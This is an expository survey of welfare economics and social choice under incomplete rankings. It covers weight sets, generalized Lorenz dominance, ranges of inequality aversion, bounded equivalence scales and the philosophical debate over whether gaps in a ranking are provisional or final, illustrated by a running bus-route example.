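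Using the midpoint of each person's range can produce a cycle, because the midpoints for two successive moves need not add up to the midpoint for the combined move. Suppose Ines has three functions. Moving from x to y brings her 0, 1 or 0 points, depending on the function, and moving from y to z brings her 0, 0 or 1. Moving from x to z then brings her 0, 1 or 1. All three ranges run from 0 to 1, so each midpoint is 0.5. If Karl loses 0.4 at each step and has equal weight, y beats x and z beats y. But he loses 0.8 in the full move from x to z, so x beats z, which completes the cycle.

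This does not contradict the 2015 theorem, under which the town can select one function for each person in a particular case. Danan's result shows that a standing rule cannot make such selections using information about only two options at a time. This remains impossible even if the restriction is weakened to permit rules that first rescale everyone's utilities to a common range.

Danan proposes giving up one of two conditions on society's ranking. If the ranking may be incomplete but must satisfy independence, continuity and the full Pareto condition, it must use a fixed weight set. Society then ranks x at least as high as y only when x ranks at least as high under every weighting in that set, for every combination of individual functions. The weight set is unique once the scales of the functions are fixed.

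This version is also easy to compute. Because the combinations are unrestricted, the worst case for x is when each person's difference is at the bottom of their range. We can therefore apply the earlier test for a ratio bound, G ≥ rL, to those lowest differences. Suppose the town reserves a seat for Ines on the express, so crowding no longer matters and the express is worth 12 to her for certain. Compared with the old route, she gains 8 and Karl loses at most 3. Compared with the minibus, she gains 6 and he loses at most 1. With a bound of 2, the express with the reserved seat is better than both, even though Karl is still unsure about the walk.

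The alternative is to keep completeness and weaken independence. With an added condition of inequality aversion, each option's score is then the lowest that any weighting in the set gives it, using each person's lowest utility. If the weights add up to 1 and neither weight is more than twice the other, the minibus ranks first with about 5.3, followed by the old route with 5 and the express with about 4.3.

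Like maximin, this minimum rule depends on how well off people are, not only on their gains and losses. It therefore requires more interpersonal information than Sen's method, but it gives a complete ranking.

The rule can also rank a coin toss above both of its possible outcomes. If one outcome gives Ines 8 and Karl 2 and the other reverses the numbers, each scores 4 with the same weights. A fair toss between them gives both people an expected 5, so it scores 5. This violates independence, which requires the toss to be exactly as good as its outcomes when they are equally good. The violation will appeal to anyone who thinks that giving both people a fair chance is itself valuable.

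Danan also combines the two approaches. Society uses the unanimous ranking wherever that ranking compares two options, and otherwise uses the minimum rule with the same set of weights. This rule never contradicts the unanimous ranking.

### Values that no finite weight can trade off

All of these results assume continuity, which excludes people who care about some things only as tie-breakers. McCarthy and colleagues drop both continuity and completeness. Their example is a person who finds fame and love roughly comparable, in that she cannot rank one unit of fame against one unit of love but prefers two units of either to one unit of the other. Money matters to her only when two options are equal in fame and love, so no amount of money makes up for losing a little of both.

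No set of ordinary utility functions represents this preference. McCarthy and colleagues instead give each option a list of three numbers. The first two are different averages of fame and love, and the third is money. One list ranks above another if it is at least as high on both averages and higher on at least one. If two lists tie on both averages, the one with more money ranks higher.

With finitely many people, their theorem again makes society's ranking a sum, but of lists instead of single numbers. It requires independence for every person and for society, along with several Pareto conditions. One of these implies that if one person cannot compare two options and everyone else is indifferent between them, society cannot compare them either. The theorem does not assume interpersonal comparisons, and it also covers infinite populations, such as an unending series of generations. For an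 infinite population, the ranking need not come from adding everyone up, but if we divide the population into two groups, it still splits into a separate contribution from each.

This theorem covers more kinds of preference than the 2015 result but establishes less about how society's functions relate to particular functions in each person's set. It also shows that a ratio bound is not always enough to describe a disagreement about trade-offs. If one official treats safety as infinitely more important than travel time and another trades them at a finite rate, we cannot represent both views by positive numbers in a bounded range.

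### Dividing goods when people cannot weigh them

Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, argues that requiring agreement across so many functions leaves almost everything unranked under the Pareto criterion but not under utilitarian rankings, at least when the task is to divide a fixed stock of goods.

Mandler considers people whose choices depend on circumstances such as what they already own or when they choose. He counts such a person as finding x at least as good as y only if she would find it so in all of these circumstances. This leaves some options unranked, so more allocations are Pareto optimal, meaning that no feasible change would be better for somebody and at least as good for everyone else. Every allocation close to an optimal one may also be optimal. If a small pollution problem appears, for example, the existing allocation may remain optimal,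 so the Pareto criterion gives no reason to correct the problem.

Suppose the town has 12 hours of home care and 12 travel passes to divide between Ines and Karl. Each of them wants more of both, but neither can weigh care against travel at all. If one of them loses an hour of care, no number of passes definitely makes up for it. Every division that hands out all the hours and passes is therefore Pareto optimal, including one that gives Karl almost everything.

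Mandler's planner does not weigh care against travel either, but does compare people within each category. Suppose the benefit of each good is the logarithm of the amount a person receives, and the planner counts Ines's benefit from care twice as much as Karl's. If she receives a hours, the weighted total for care is 2 ln a + ln(12 − a), which is highest when a is 8. If the planner counts their benefits from travel equally, each receives 6 passes. The relative importance of care and travel does not affect either result, because each category has its own total and its own stock. Exactly one division is therefore best, even though the planner's ranking of all possible divisions still has gaps.

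This result requires each extra unit of a good to add less benefit than the one before. It also requires separability, meaning that the benefit of care does not depend on how many passes a person has. Without separability there can be many best divisions, but Mandler proves that the number of independent directions in which they can vary is at most one less than the number of goods. With 1,000 people and two goods, the best divisions can vary in at most one direction, while the Pareto optima can vary in 1,998.

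The planner's best division may not be Pareto optimal. Suppose the planner treats Ines and Karl alike and gives each 6 hours of care and 6 travel passes, but Ines is sure that she values care more than travel and Karl is sure of the opposite. Both would gain if she traded some of her passes for some of his hours. If they become unsure enough about the relative value of care and travel, neither will definitely prefer the trade, and the equal division will be Pareto optimal. Mandler shows that under separability this happens whenever people's preferences are incomplete enough. But that is partly because incomplete preferences make the Pareto test easier to pass.

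Mandler acknowledges that the method does not help with decisions other than distribution, such as how much consumption to give up now to reduce carbon pollution. When people cannot weigh the present against the future, the planner has the same difficulty. In the example, the planner can divide the care and the passes, but the method gives no guidance on how much of the budget should have gone to each.

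The method also assumes exact comparisons between people within each category, which Mandler says are neither harder nor easier to make when preferences have gaps. If the planner can say only that Ines's benefit from care counts for between one and two times as much as Karl's, there is no longer a single best division of care, and Ines could get anywhere from 6 to 8 hours. That range is still much narrower than the one the Pareto criterion allows, which includes almost any amount between 0 and 12 hours.

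## Ranking without agreeing on how much inequality matters

With a fixed welfare weight, Karl's next point of welfare counts the same whether he is thriving or desperate. Many people think a point matters more to someone who is badly off, but they disagree about how much more. We can handle this disagreement the same way we handle disagreement over weights. A social welfare function gives each distribution of welfare a score, and different functions give different amounts of priority to the worse off. We take a family of these functions and rank x at least as high as y only when every function in the family gives x at least as high a score. This is another multi-utility representation, but of society's judgement instead of one person's preferences.

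Each added assumption narrows the family and, as with weight sets, can add rankings.

### Ignoring who is who

The weakest assumption is that the score rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. Weighted sums with any positive weights satisfy it, so the functions that satisfy it all rank one option above another only when the Pareto ranking also places it higher.

Suppose we add anonymity, meaning that the score stays the same if two people swap places. Only the list of welfare levels then matters, so we can sort each option's levels from lowest to highest and compare the options rank by rank. Option x is at least as good as y if the worst-off person under x is at least as well off as the worst-off person under y, and likewise at every higher rank. This is the Suppes–Sen grading principle, after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. *Impersonality and Collective Quasi-Orderings* (Sen 2017)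 gives the formal treatment.

The express bus gives Ines 12 and Karl 4, while the old route gives Ines 4 and Karl 7. A ratio bound of 3 left these options unranked. Under the grading principle, the express is better because the worse-off person has 4 either way and the better-off person has 12 instead of 7.

The same test is called rank dominance when applied to incomes. Saposnik's *On evaluating income distributions* (1983) shows that an attainable distribution is Pareto optimal if no other attainable distribution rank-dominates it. The converse holds only if the set of attainable distributions has a symmetry that he calls equal opportunity. If the old route and the express are the only options, both are Pareto optimal, although the express rank-dominates the old route. If the town could also run a mirror-image express that gave Ines 4 and Karl 12, the old route would no longer be Pareto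 optimal.

### Adding a preference for equality

Under the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, never makes things worse. If the score is the sum of g(u) over all people, where u is a person's welfare, then g must be concave, so each extra point of welfare adds no more to the score than the one before.

In 1970 Anthony Atkinson asked when all such functions agree about two distributions with the same total. They agree exactly when one distribution's Lorenz curve lies nowhere below the other's. The curve plots the share of the total held by the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) call this result surprising, because economists had mostly used the curve to describe inequality, not to evaluate it. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published related work in 1969. In 1973 Partha Dasgupta,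 Sen and David Starrett dropped the requirement that the score be a sum. According to Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, the function need only be increasing, symmetric and quasi-concave, which means that averaging two distributions never gives a result worse than both. Requiring a sum therefore doesn't let us rank any more pairs of distributions at this stage.

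Anthony Shorrocks extended the test in 1983 to distributions with different totals by using cumulative amounts instead of shares. His generalized Lorenz test compares the welfare of the worst-off person in each distribution, then the combined welfare of the worst-off two, and so on. One distribution ranks at least as high as another if none of its cumulative totals is lower. The table compares (3, 4, 8), whose cumulative totals are 3, 7 and 15, with several other distributions for three people.

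| Distribution | Cumulative totals | Against (3, 4, 8) | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5, 9) | 3, 8, 17 | Better | Pareto |
| (9, 3, 5) | 3, 8, 17 | Better | Pareto and anonymity |
| (4, 4, 7) | 4, 8, 15 | Better | The same, plus aversion to inequality |
| (4, 5, 7) | 4, 9, 16 | Better | The same, plus aversion to inequality |
| (2, 5, 9) | 2, 7, 16 | Unranked | None of these is enough |

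The test also ranks the original bus options. Leaving the route alone has cumulative totals of 4 and 11, and moving it has totals of 3 and 11, so leaving it alone is better. The minibus, with 5 and 11, is better than both. The express has 4 and 16, so the test does not rank it against the minibus.

How much the last assumption adds depends on the data. Lambert and Ramos, in *Welfare Comparisons*, cite 1991 work in which rank dominance, though more demanding, did almost as well as the generalized Lorenz test in international comparisons.

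Some people reject the transfer principle. If four people have 2, 4, 6 and 8, moving one point from the third to the second makes those two equal but widens the gaps between the first and second and between the third and fourth. Chateauneuf and Moyes (2005), in *Measuring Inequality Without the Pigou–Dalton Condition*, replace the Lorenz ranking with weaker ones based on concepts such as absolute differences and deprivation.

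### Why the cumulative totals are enough

By the equivalence theorem, x passes the generalized Lorenz test against y exactly when the sum of g(u) is at least as high under x as under y for every increasing, concave g. Trannoy and Weymark trace the version for populations of equal size to a 1949 paper by Miodrag Tomić. They extend it to unequal sizes by repeating each person's welfare until the populations match, so that groups of three and two both become groups of six.

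We start the proof with functions that count each person's welfare only up to a cap t. Suppose there are n people, and Cₖ is the total welfare of the worst-off k. The capped total is the smallest of the numbers Cₖ + (n − k)t, for k from 0 to n, because the cap replaces only the levels above t, and all of them. If every Cₖ is at least as high under x as under y, then so is every number in this list, and so is the smallest. The capped total is therefore at least as high under x as under y for every t.

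Over a finite set of welfare levels, every other concave function in the family is a mixture of capped functions and the plain total, apart from a constant. For example, a function that rises by 3 for each point up to 4, and by 1 for each point above 4, is the plain total plus twice the total capped at 4. The capped functions serve the same purpose here as the edges of the cone did for weights.

For the converse, suppose that the worst-off k people have a lower total under x than under y. Set the cap at the welfare of the kth person from the bottom under y. The capped total for y is then exactly its Cₖ + (n − k)t, while the capped total for x is at most its own, smaller, Cₖ + (n − k)t. So at least one function ranks y higher. (A capped function is flat above the cap, but adding a tiny multiple of the plain total makes it strictly increasing without changing the verdict.)

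Capping each value at 3 gives (2, 5, 9) a total of 8 and (3, 4, 8) a total of 9, while the uncapped totals are 16 and 15, so the two functions rank the distributions in opposite orders.

The test can also be stated in terms of poverty. A capped total equals nt minus the total amount by which people fall short of t. So x passes the test when, for every possible poverty line t, the total shortfall is no greater under x than under y.

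### A range of inequality aversion

The family of all concave functions includes some extreme ones, such as the cap of 3, under which an enormous gain for someone at 4 adds nothing. Officials who find this unreasonable can restrict the family to functions with constant inequality aversion ε. Under these functions, an extra point for someone at level u counts for 1/u^ε. When ε is 0, the score is the plain sum. If Karl is twice as well off as Ines, his next point counts half as much as hers when ε is 1 and a quarter as much when ε is 2.

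For each option in the pair that the generalized Lorenz test could not rank, the next table gives the level that would be just as good as that option if all three people had it.

| ε | (2, 5, 9) | (3, 4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.33 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.91 | 4.78 |
| 0.7 | 4.74 | 4.70 |
| 0.8 | 4.65 | 4.66 |
| 1 | 4.48 | 4.58 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 4.24 |

The switching value is just below 0.8. Officials who allow any ε from 0 to 0.7 will agree that (2, 5, 9) is better, while those who allow any ε from 1 to 2 will agree that (3, 4, 8) is better. A range from 0 to 2 leaves the pair unranked. The choice of range therefore needs as much justification as the choice of a single ε, and the switching value, like the ratio G/L, is worth publishing.

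Checking only the two ends of the range was enough for weights, but it can miss a change in the ranking here. For example, if ε ranges from 0 to 2, (2, 2, 15) is better than (1, 8, 8) at both ends. When ε is 0, its total is higher, at 19 against 17. When ε is 2, it is better because its worst-off person has 2 instead of 1. But when ε is 1, the score depends on the product of the levels, which is 60 for (2, 2, 15) and 64 for (1, 8, 8). The 15 matters most at low values of ε, the 1 at high values, and the middle person's 8 in between, so (1, 8, 8) is better for values from about 0.6 to 1.25.

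The shortcut for weights fails here because the function for ε = 1 is not a mixture of the functions for 0 and 2. If the levels of both distributions are sorted into one list, the number of reversals as ε varies is at most one less than the number of times the list switches from one distribution to the other. If it switches only once, the ranking cannot reverse. Here the list is 1, then 2 and 2, then 8 and 8, then 15, which switches three times, so there can be at most two reversals.

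The same problem arises when someone consults only the two most familiar rules, the utilitarian sum and leximin. Leximin compares the worst-off people first and moves up a rank whenever there is a tie. Both rules rank (2, 2, 15) above (1, 8, 8), although many moderate functions do not. *Utility vs equity* (Blackorby and Donaldson 1977) proposes quasi-orderings for conflicts between total welfare and its distribution. *When do utilitarianism and egalitarianism agree on evaluation?* (Kamaga 2018) characterises where the sum and leximin agree, using a strong form of the transfer principle and a condition on combining transfers towards and away from the worse off. Their agreement is a reasonable standard for someone torn between those two rules, but a poor substitute for agreement among everyone whose views lie between them.

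However, checking both ends is enough for a similar problem that arises when policies change how many people exist. Critical-level theories set a welfare level c at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse, and a critical band allows a range of values for c. Trannoy and Weymark compare five people with welfare levels of 5, 5, 10, 15 and 25 to four people at −20, 0, 20 and 40. They add a fifth person at c to the smaller population and apply the generalized Lorenz test. The larger population is better if c is 10, but the two are unranked if c is above 20. Raising c can only help the smaller population, so if the verdict is the same at both ends of the band, it holds throughout. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, derive a set of critical levels from conditions on how society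 ranks lotteries. They then add the condition that a lottery cannot be better than another if none of its possible outcomes is at least as good as any of the other's. They show that this reduces the set to a single level and removes the gaps.

### Conditions that lead to a set of functions

Constant inequality aversion is convenient, but nothing so far requires it. Miyagishima and Yoshida ask which families follow from more basic conditions. They consider a social ranking of welfare levels that may leave some pairs unranked. They impose continuity, the transfer principle, strong Pareto (an option is better if somebody gains and nobody loses) and separability (the ranking of two options does not depend on the welfare levels of people unaffected by the choice). Under the resulting criterion, one option is at least as good as another exactly when every sum in a set ranks it at least as high.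 The terms of each sum are continuous, increasing and concave in welfare. Miyagishima and Yoshida interpret the set as disagreement within society about inequality aversion, which they think is especially relevant to global environmental policy and responses to pandemics. They describe their result as the first of its kind for such disagreements.

If the ranking has no gaps, similar conditions yield a single sum. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) lists them as anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and separability. Miyagishima and Yoshida do not list anonymity, but for sums the transfer principle already implies it. If Karl's points counted for more than Ines's when the two were equally well off, then moving a little welfare to Ines from a very slightly better-off Karl would lower the score, which the principle forbids.

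These conditions don't determine how large the set is. It could contain one function or every concave function. If it contains every concave function, the result is the generalized Lorenz test. Officials still have to decide which degrees of inequality aversion to admit. They might also question separability because, like the extended Pareto rule, it rules out weights that depend on people's rank.

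### Households with different needs

Analysts usually apply these tests to income. A couple with an income of 6 is less well off than a single person with 6, so analysts need to adjust for household needs. One way is to divide each household's income by a number from an equivalence scale. If a couple counts as 1.5 single people, an income of 6 becomes 4. But researchers have proposed many such scales. Fleurbaey, Hagneré and Trannoy (2001) cite a list of thirty-four in *Welfare Comparisons With Bounded Equivalence Scales*.

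In 1987, Atkinson and François Bourguignon avoided choosing a scale by only ranking household types by need. Besides the usual assumptions about income, they assumed that at any given income, an extra dollar does more good in a needier household, and that this advantage shrinks as income rises. All functions that meet these assumptions agree that one distribution is at least as good as another exactly when it passes a series of generalized Lorenz tests, a condition called sequential dominance. The tests apply first to the neediest type alone, then to the two neediest types pooled, and so on until everyone is included. The stages correspond to extreme functions that count income up to a cap in the neediest types and ignore everyone else. Ebert (2000), in *Sequential Generalized Lorenz Dominance and Transfer Principles*, characterises the same ranking by the transfers one must approve of to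 accept it.

Lambert and Ramos give an example in which the test fails. Each single person gives up $1, and each couple receives $1 from the single people and $1 from outside.

| | Couples | Singles | Cumulative totals for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 6, 8 | 6, 6, 6 | 4, 10, 16, 22, 28, 36 |
| After | 6, 8, 10 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 10, 15, 21, 29, 39 |

Taken alone, the couples are clearly better off, but the pooled totals cross, so the change is unranked. Lambert and Ramos think most analysts would favour it. They add the assumption that the value of an extra dollar, and the advantage of giving it to a needier household, both fall more and more slowly as income rises. Under this assumption, the change is an improvement.

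Fleurbaey and colleagues object that sequential dominance leaves too many pairs unranked because it considers functions that no practitioner would accept. Under some of these, a couple with ten times a single person's income has the same priority as the single person. Under others, need makes no difference, and these block the change in the example. Their remedy is to put bounds on the equivalence scale. If experts agree that a couple needs between 1.3 and 1.7 times a single person's income, then a couple with less than $13,000 has priority over a single person with $10,000, and a couple with more than $17,000 does not. The experts may disagree about couples with incomes in between.

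Their test uses two poverty lines, one for singles and one for couples, with the couples' line between 1.3 and 1.7 times as high. A change is an improvement if it does not increase the total shortfall for any such pair of lines. In the example, the singles' shortfall rises by at most 3, and it reaches 3 only when their line is 6 or higher. The couples' line is then at least 7.8, and their shortfall falls by at least 3.8. The total shortfall does not rise at lower lines either, so the change is an improvement. The same holds whenever a couple needs at least 7/6 as much as a single person. The lowest ratio that Fleurbaey and colleagues consider possible is about 1.19, which is above 7/6.

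Putting bounds on the equivalence scale is like replacing free weights with a ratio bound, and the case for it is strong. An exact scale is hard to defend, but nearly everyone would accept that a couple needs more than a single person does, and at most twice as much. Ooghe and Lambert's *On Bounded Dominance Criteria* builds such lower and upper bounds into sequential tests.

### Comparing levels as well as gains

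All these tests compare how well off different people are. A critic may object that this assumes far more than Sen's method does, and the bus example supports the objection. Lowering both of Ines's numbers by 3, as we did at the start, doesn't change any ranking based on a weighted sum. But it changes the cumulative totals to 1 and 8 for the old route and 3 and 8 for the move, so moving the route becomes better. The generalized Lorenz test could rank this pair without agreement on inequality aversion only because we treated Ines's and Karl's levels as known.

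The tests need different information. The grading principle needs only the order of people's levels. The generalized Lorenz test also needs their gains and losses in a common unit, but the position of the common zero does not matter. Constant inequality aversion requires a meaningful zero as well. If we add 10 to everyone's welfare, (2, 5, 9) and (3, 4, 8) become (12, 15, 19) and (13, 14, 18), and the switching value rises from about 0.8 to about 2.8. Officials who allow ε from 1 to 2 would then reverse their ranking, so a range for ε has no definite meaning until zero welfare is defined.

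Income has a natural zero and unit, but an analyst who uses it to compare people has to assume that those with equal incomes are equally well off, or at least have equal claims. Sequential dominance and bounded equivalence scales relax this assumption between household types but not within them, so two single people with the same income still count as equals even if one of them is ill.

A better reply is to allow rough comparisons of levels too, which the grading principle can use. Under this principle, option x is at least as good as y if we can match people's situations under x one-to-one with those under y, so that each situation under x is definitely at least as good as its match. We only need to compare the matched pairs. Pivato (2010), in *Aggregation of incomplete ordinal preferences with approximate interpersonal comparisons*, characterises this ranking, along with approximate versions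 of maximin and leximin. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* reports that even very weak assumptions about comparability can let us rank far more options than the Pareto criterion does.

For the generalized Lorenz test, officials can treat possible errors in the levels as another range and rank two options only if the ranking holds throughout it. Leaving the bus route alone is better than moving it as long as Ines's numbers are less than 1 point too high relative to Karl's. Officials can therefore rank these two options if they are confident of her level to within half a point, but not if it might be 3 points too high. The express still ranks above the old route if her numbers are too high, but not if they are even slightly too low, because the worse-off person would then have more than 4 under the old route and only 4 under the express.

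## Deciding whether a gap in the ranking is provisional or final

Officials may be unable to rank two bus plans because nobody has measured how well off Ines is, in which case better measurement may make a ranking possible. But if nothing about Ines and Karl settles how much his loss counts against her gain, more measurement is a waste of money. Both gaps look the same in a table of verdicts, so officials have to work out which kind they have before deciding what to do.

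### Tentative and assertive gaps

Sen calls a gap tentative if more information or thought might close it, and assertive if they would not. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) illustrates an assertive gap with a man called Ashraf, who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anybody, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. After thinking as hard as he can, Ashraf concludes that neither option is at least as good as the other. Sen thinks that completed reasoning can end this way. Ashraf can still rank many other pairs of options. For instance, he would sacrifice Nineveh to save the whole of Syria.

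Sen's example of a tentative gap is Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better. One stack was very likely larger or more luscious, but the ass had not worked out which. A tentative gap may therefore come from too little thought, even when no information is missing. Sen points out that people don't automatically know everything that follows from what they know, or they would solve every mathematical puzzle at once. So an official who has all the facts about Ines and Karl may still have a tentative gap.

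One person's preferences can contain both provisional and final gaps. Pivato remarks that someone who has never drunk yak milk or camel milk may have no opinion about which is better. They would probably form one after tasting both. But if one life is healthier and another is freer, a person may know both lives thoroughly and still be unable to rank them.

Bellanca and Biggeri (2013), in *Capabilities and Human Dilemmas*, discuss a similar case from Sen's earlier book *The Idea of Justice* (2009), in which a woman compares having a medical treatment with visiting a foreign country. Her judgement may depend on what she knows about her health, so they class the gap as provisional. But they object that Sen makes incompleteness look too manageable. They argue that it comes from conflicting points of view, not from missing information, and that it matters most in dilemmas that threaten a person's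 sense of who she is. Their claim about where incompleteness comes from is too sweeping. In one of their own examples, a diner who cares only about taste cannot rank the dishes on a menu because he has not tried them, and he can close that gap by tasting them.

A gap can also be final even though there is a right answer. Sen mentions information that nobody can ever get in practice, especially about the future effects of a decision. If the town cannot find out who will live on Karl's street in thirty years, it may never know which route would have been better for them.

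### Levi's unresolved conflicts

Isaac Levi developed a related account in *Hard Choices* (1986). He rejected the assumption that a person always has a single ranking of her values, and argued that people must often choose before they have balanced their values against each other. *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) describes such a person as having two or more numerical value functions, each a permissible way to evaluate the options. Every mixture of permissible functions is also permissible. Levi allows her to choose any option that ranks highest under at least one permissible function.

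This is close to a weight set, but Levi starts with the conflict that produces the gaps, while Sen starts with a ranking and asks whether its gaps will last. Levi's main concern is what a person should do while the conflict is unresolved. Sen sees no disagreement here, and in a footnote he credits Levi with showing that the question of what to do remains even when the incompleteness is tentative.

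Levi's rule about mixtures shows why the source of a gap matters. If two officials want to give Karl weights of 1/4 and 4, a weight of 1 is an obvious compromise, so it makes sense to count it as permissible. But suppose Karl either has a painful knee, which would make his weight 4, or is healthy, which would make it 1/4. Then his weight cannot be 1. Adding mixtures never changes the intersection ranking, so including 1 does no harm there, but an official who then chose a plan because it was best at a weight of 1 would be relying on a weight she knows is wrong.

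Sen and Levi also replied to each other in a 2004 issue of *Synthese*, Sen in "Incompleteness and Reasoned Choice" and Levi in "Amartya Sen". According to *Optimization and Beyond*, Levi's analysis implies that Sen gives poor advice about choosing from an incomplete ranking. That dispute concerns what to do about a gap, so someone could side with Levi and still use Sen's distinction between tentative and assertive gaps.

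### Four readings of the same range

Suppose again that Karl's weight runs from half to twice Ines's. We can understand this range in at least four ways, and each suggests a different next step.

| Reading | What the range means | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One ratio is correct, but nobody knows which | Research |
| Disagreement | Different judges accept different ratios | Negotiation |
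| Vagueness | "Better overall" is not precise enough to fix a ratio | Stipulation |
| No fact | Neither option is at least as good as the other | Acceptance of the gap |

The arithmetic is the same in all four cases, but which claims are true depends on the reading. One example is the statement "Either moving the route is better, or leaving it alone is at least as good." If the officials are merely ignorant, one half is true, but they don't know which. If they disagree, they all accept the whole statement but accept different halves of it. If there is no fact that ranks the options, both halves are false, as Sen says of the corresponding claims about Nineveh.

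Vagueness is more complicated. On a standard theory called supervaluation, a statement is definitely true if it is true on every reasonable way of making its vague words precise. Each ratio from 1/2 to 2 is one way of making "better overall" precise. The statement is true at every ratio in this range, so it is definitely true, but neither of its two parts is definitely true.

People can reach a single ratio by negotiation or stipulation, but they are then choosing the ratio rather than discovering it. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen considers relative weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and observes that people who hold these views implicitly agree that the weight is no higher than 1/2 and no lower than 1/5. They could then agree on 1/3, but that would be a decision about how to proceed. Bellanca and Biggeri report that Sen requires public discussion and democratic acceptance when such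 weights apply to a group.

Theorists sometimes model these cases separately. *Risky social choice with incomplete or noisy interpersonal comparisons of well-being* first considers incomplete comparisons, then comparisons that are complete but unknown to the planner. But officials may be unsure how large Karl's loss is and also disagree about how much it should count, so a single range may require both research and negotiation.

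### Is "better overall" just vague?

The philosopher John Broome defends the vagueness reading in Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022). He compares a reddish orange with a series of colours that runs from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, colours near the purple end are definitely not, and there are borderline cases in between. Broome asks whether there is also a middle zone where a colour is definitely not redder than the orange, definitely not less red, and definitely not equally red. He calls this hard incommensurateness and denies that "better than" has such a zone.

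Broome used to rely on the collapsing principle. It implies that if x is definitely not better than y, but it is not definite that y is not better than x, then y is definitely better. The rationale is that y has some claim to being better, while x has none. This would rule out a hard zone with vague edges, because an option at the edge would be both definitely better and borderline.

Broome has since accepted a counterexample by Luke Elson. Elson prefers large countries for his holidays, and size makes no other difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France might count as better than Ireland. By the principle, France is then definitely better, which is possible only if it is definitely large. The same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not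 large, which is a contradiction. Broome still thinks that the principle may hold in ordinary cases, but he no longer rests his argument on it.

His main argument now concerns mistakes spread over several choices. Broome's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving France to fight the Germans. Similarly, suppose the town turns down the new bus route with the better shelter and keeps the old route, then a year later switches to the new route without the shelter. Ines and Karl are both worse off than they would have been under the plan the town turned down.

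Let k be Karl's weight when Ines's is 1. With the shelter, Ines would have gained 4.2 points from the new route and Karl would have lost 3.8, so the town was wrong to reject it if k is below about 1.1. Without the shelter, she gains 4 and he loses 4, so the town was wrong to switch if k is above 1. Every possible k meets at least one of these conditions. On the vagueness reading, the town therefore definitely chose a worse option at least once, even if it is not definite when. If there is a hard gap, the town did not choose a worse option either time. Broome thinks the vagueness reading gives the right answer here.

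This is a good argument against hard gaps, but it does not favour vagueness over ignorance, because the town has also made at least one mistake if k has an unknown true value. Broome does not conclude that the town must stick with its earlier decision. If rejecting the shelter was the mistake, switching routes a year later may be a sensible, though costly, way to correct it.

Ruth Chang replies to the vagueness theorists in the same volume, and her strongest objection concerns stipulation. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can settle the matter by deciding to call him bald. But someone torn between careers in investment banking and interior design cannot settle which is better by deciding to call banking better. Chang says this holds even when little is at stake, as when a teacher compares two very different finger paintings. If she is right, the town can set Karl's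 weight at 1 to get on with its work, but doing so would not show that his loss matters exactly as much as Ines's gain.

Chang also thinks that people should be free to change direction in life, even if they lose something by it. Someone might choose design over banking, and later reasonably choose a banking job without the bonus that came with the original offer. The vagueness reading implies that at least one of these choices was wrong, which Chang counts against it. Her point has some force when a person is shaping her own life. It has much less force for a town, which has no life of its own to redirect and has left both Ines and Karl without a shelter.

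Chang proposes instead that options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. On this view, the two careers are comparable even though none of the usual three relations holds. She thinks that when options are on a par, a person can create a new reason to choose one by committing herself to it. An official could hardly do the same for Ines or Karl, because a reason she created by committing herself to one would look like favouritism to the other.

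### Putting probabilities on the weights

If a gap is due to ignorance, it seems natural to give each possible weighting a probability and rank the options by their probability-weighted averages. Sen accepts probability-weighted values when the probabilities are reliable and we accept the axioms behind the method. But welfare weights raise a further difficulty, even if everyone agrees on the probabilities.

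Suppose A's weight is equally likely to be 4 times B's or a quarter of B's. If we fix A's weight at 1, B's weight is either 1/4 or 4, which averages 2.125. If we fix B's weight at 1 instead, A's weight averages 2.125. So whichever person's weight we fix, the other person counts more than twice as much on average.

The choice can decide whether a plan goes ahead. The table shows the weighted result of giving A 1 point and taking 1 point from B.

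| | A counts 4 times as much | B counts 4 times as much | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's weight fixed at 1 | 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 | 1 − 4 = −3 | −1.125 |
| B's weight fixed at 1 | 4 − 1 = +3 | 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 | +1.125 |

In each column, both calculations give the same answer about whether the plan is an improvement, but different answers about how large the gain or loss is. Changing the fixed person from A to B multiplies the results in one column by 4 and divides those in the other by 4. This has the same effect on the verdict as keeping A fixed and changing the odds from even to 16 to 1.

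Making the weights add up to 1 doesn't make averaging them neutral. With only A and B, each has an average weight of 0.5, and the plan makes no difference overall. If we add a third person, C, whose weight always equals A's, the average weights become about 0.31 for A and 0.39 for B, so the plan makes things worse overall, although it doesn't affect C. Taking the geometric mean of the ratios avoids this problem, since the result is 1 whoever's weight is fixed. But as in the earlier committee example, geometric means can overturn a verdict on which every weighting agrees.

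If we may rescale each weighting however we like before averaging, we can rank a pair safely only when the intersection ranking already ranks it. If every weighting favours x, so does every average. If two weightings disagree, we can make either one dominate the average by multiplying it by a large enough number.

To get further, we need to assume that something keeps the same value whichever weighting is correct, which is sometimes reasonable. Suppose the official knows how much the bus matters to Ines and is unsure only about Karl's knee. She can then fix Ines's weight at 1, and 2.125 is a genuine expected value for Karl's weight, measured in points of Ines's welfare. If she is unsure about both people, she needs a common unit for the two possibilities. For example, if the weights in that unit are 4 for A and 1 for B in one case, and 1 for A and 4 for B in the other, each person's average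 weight is 2.5.

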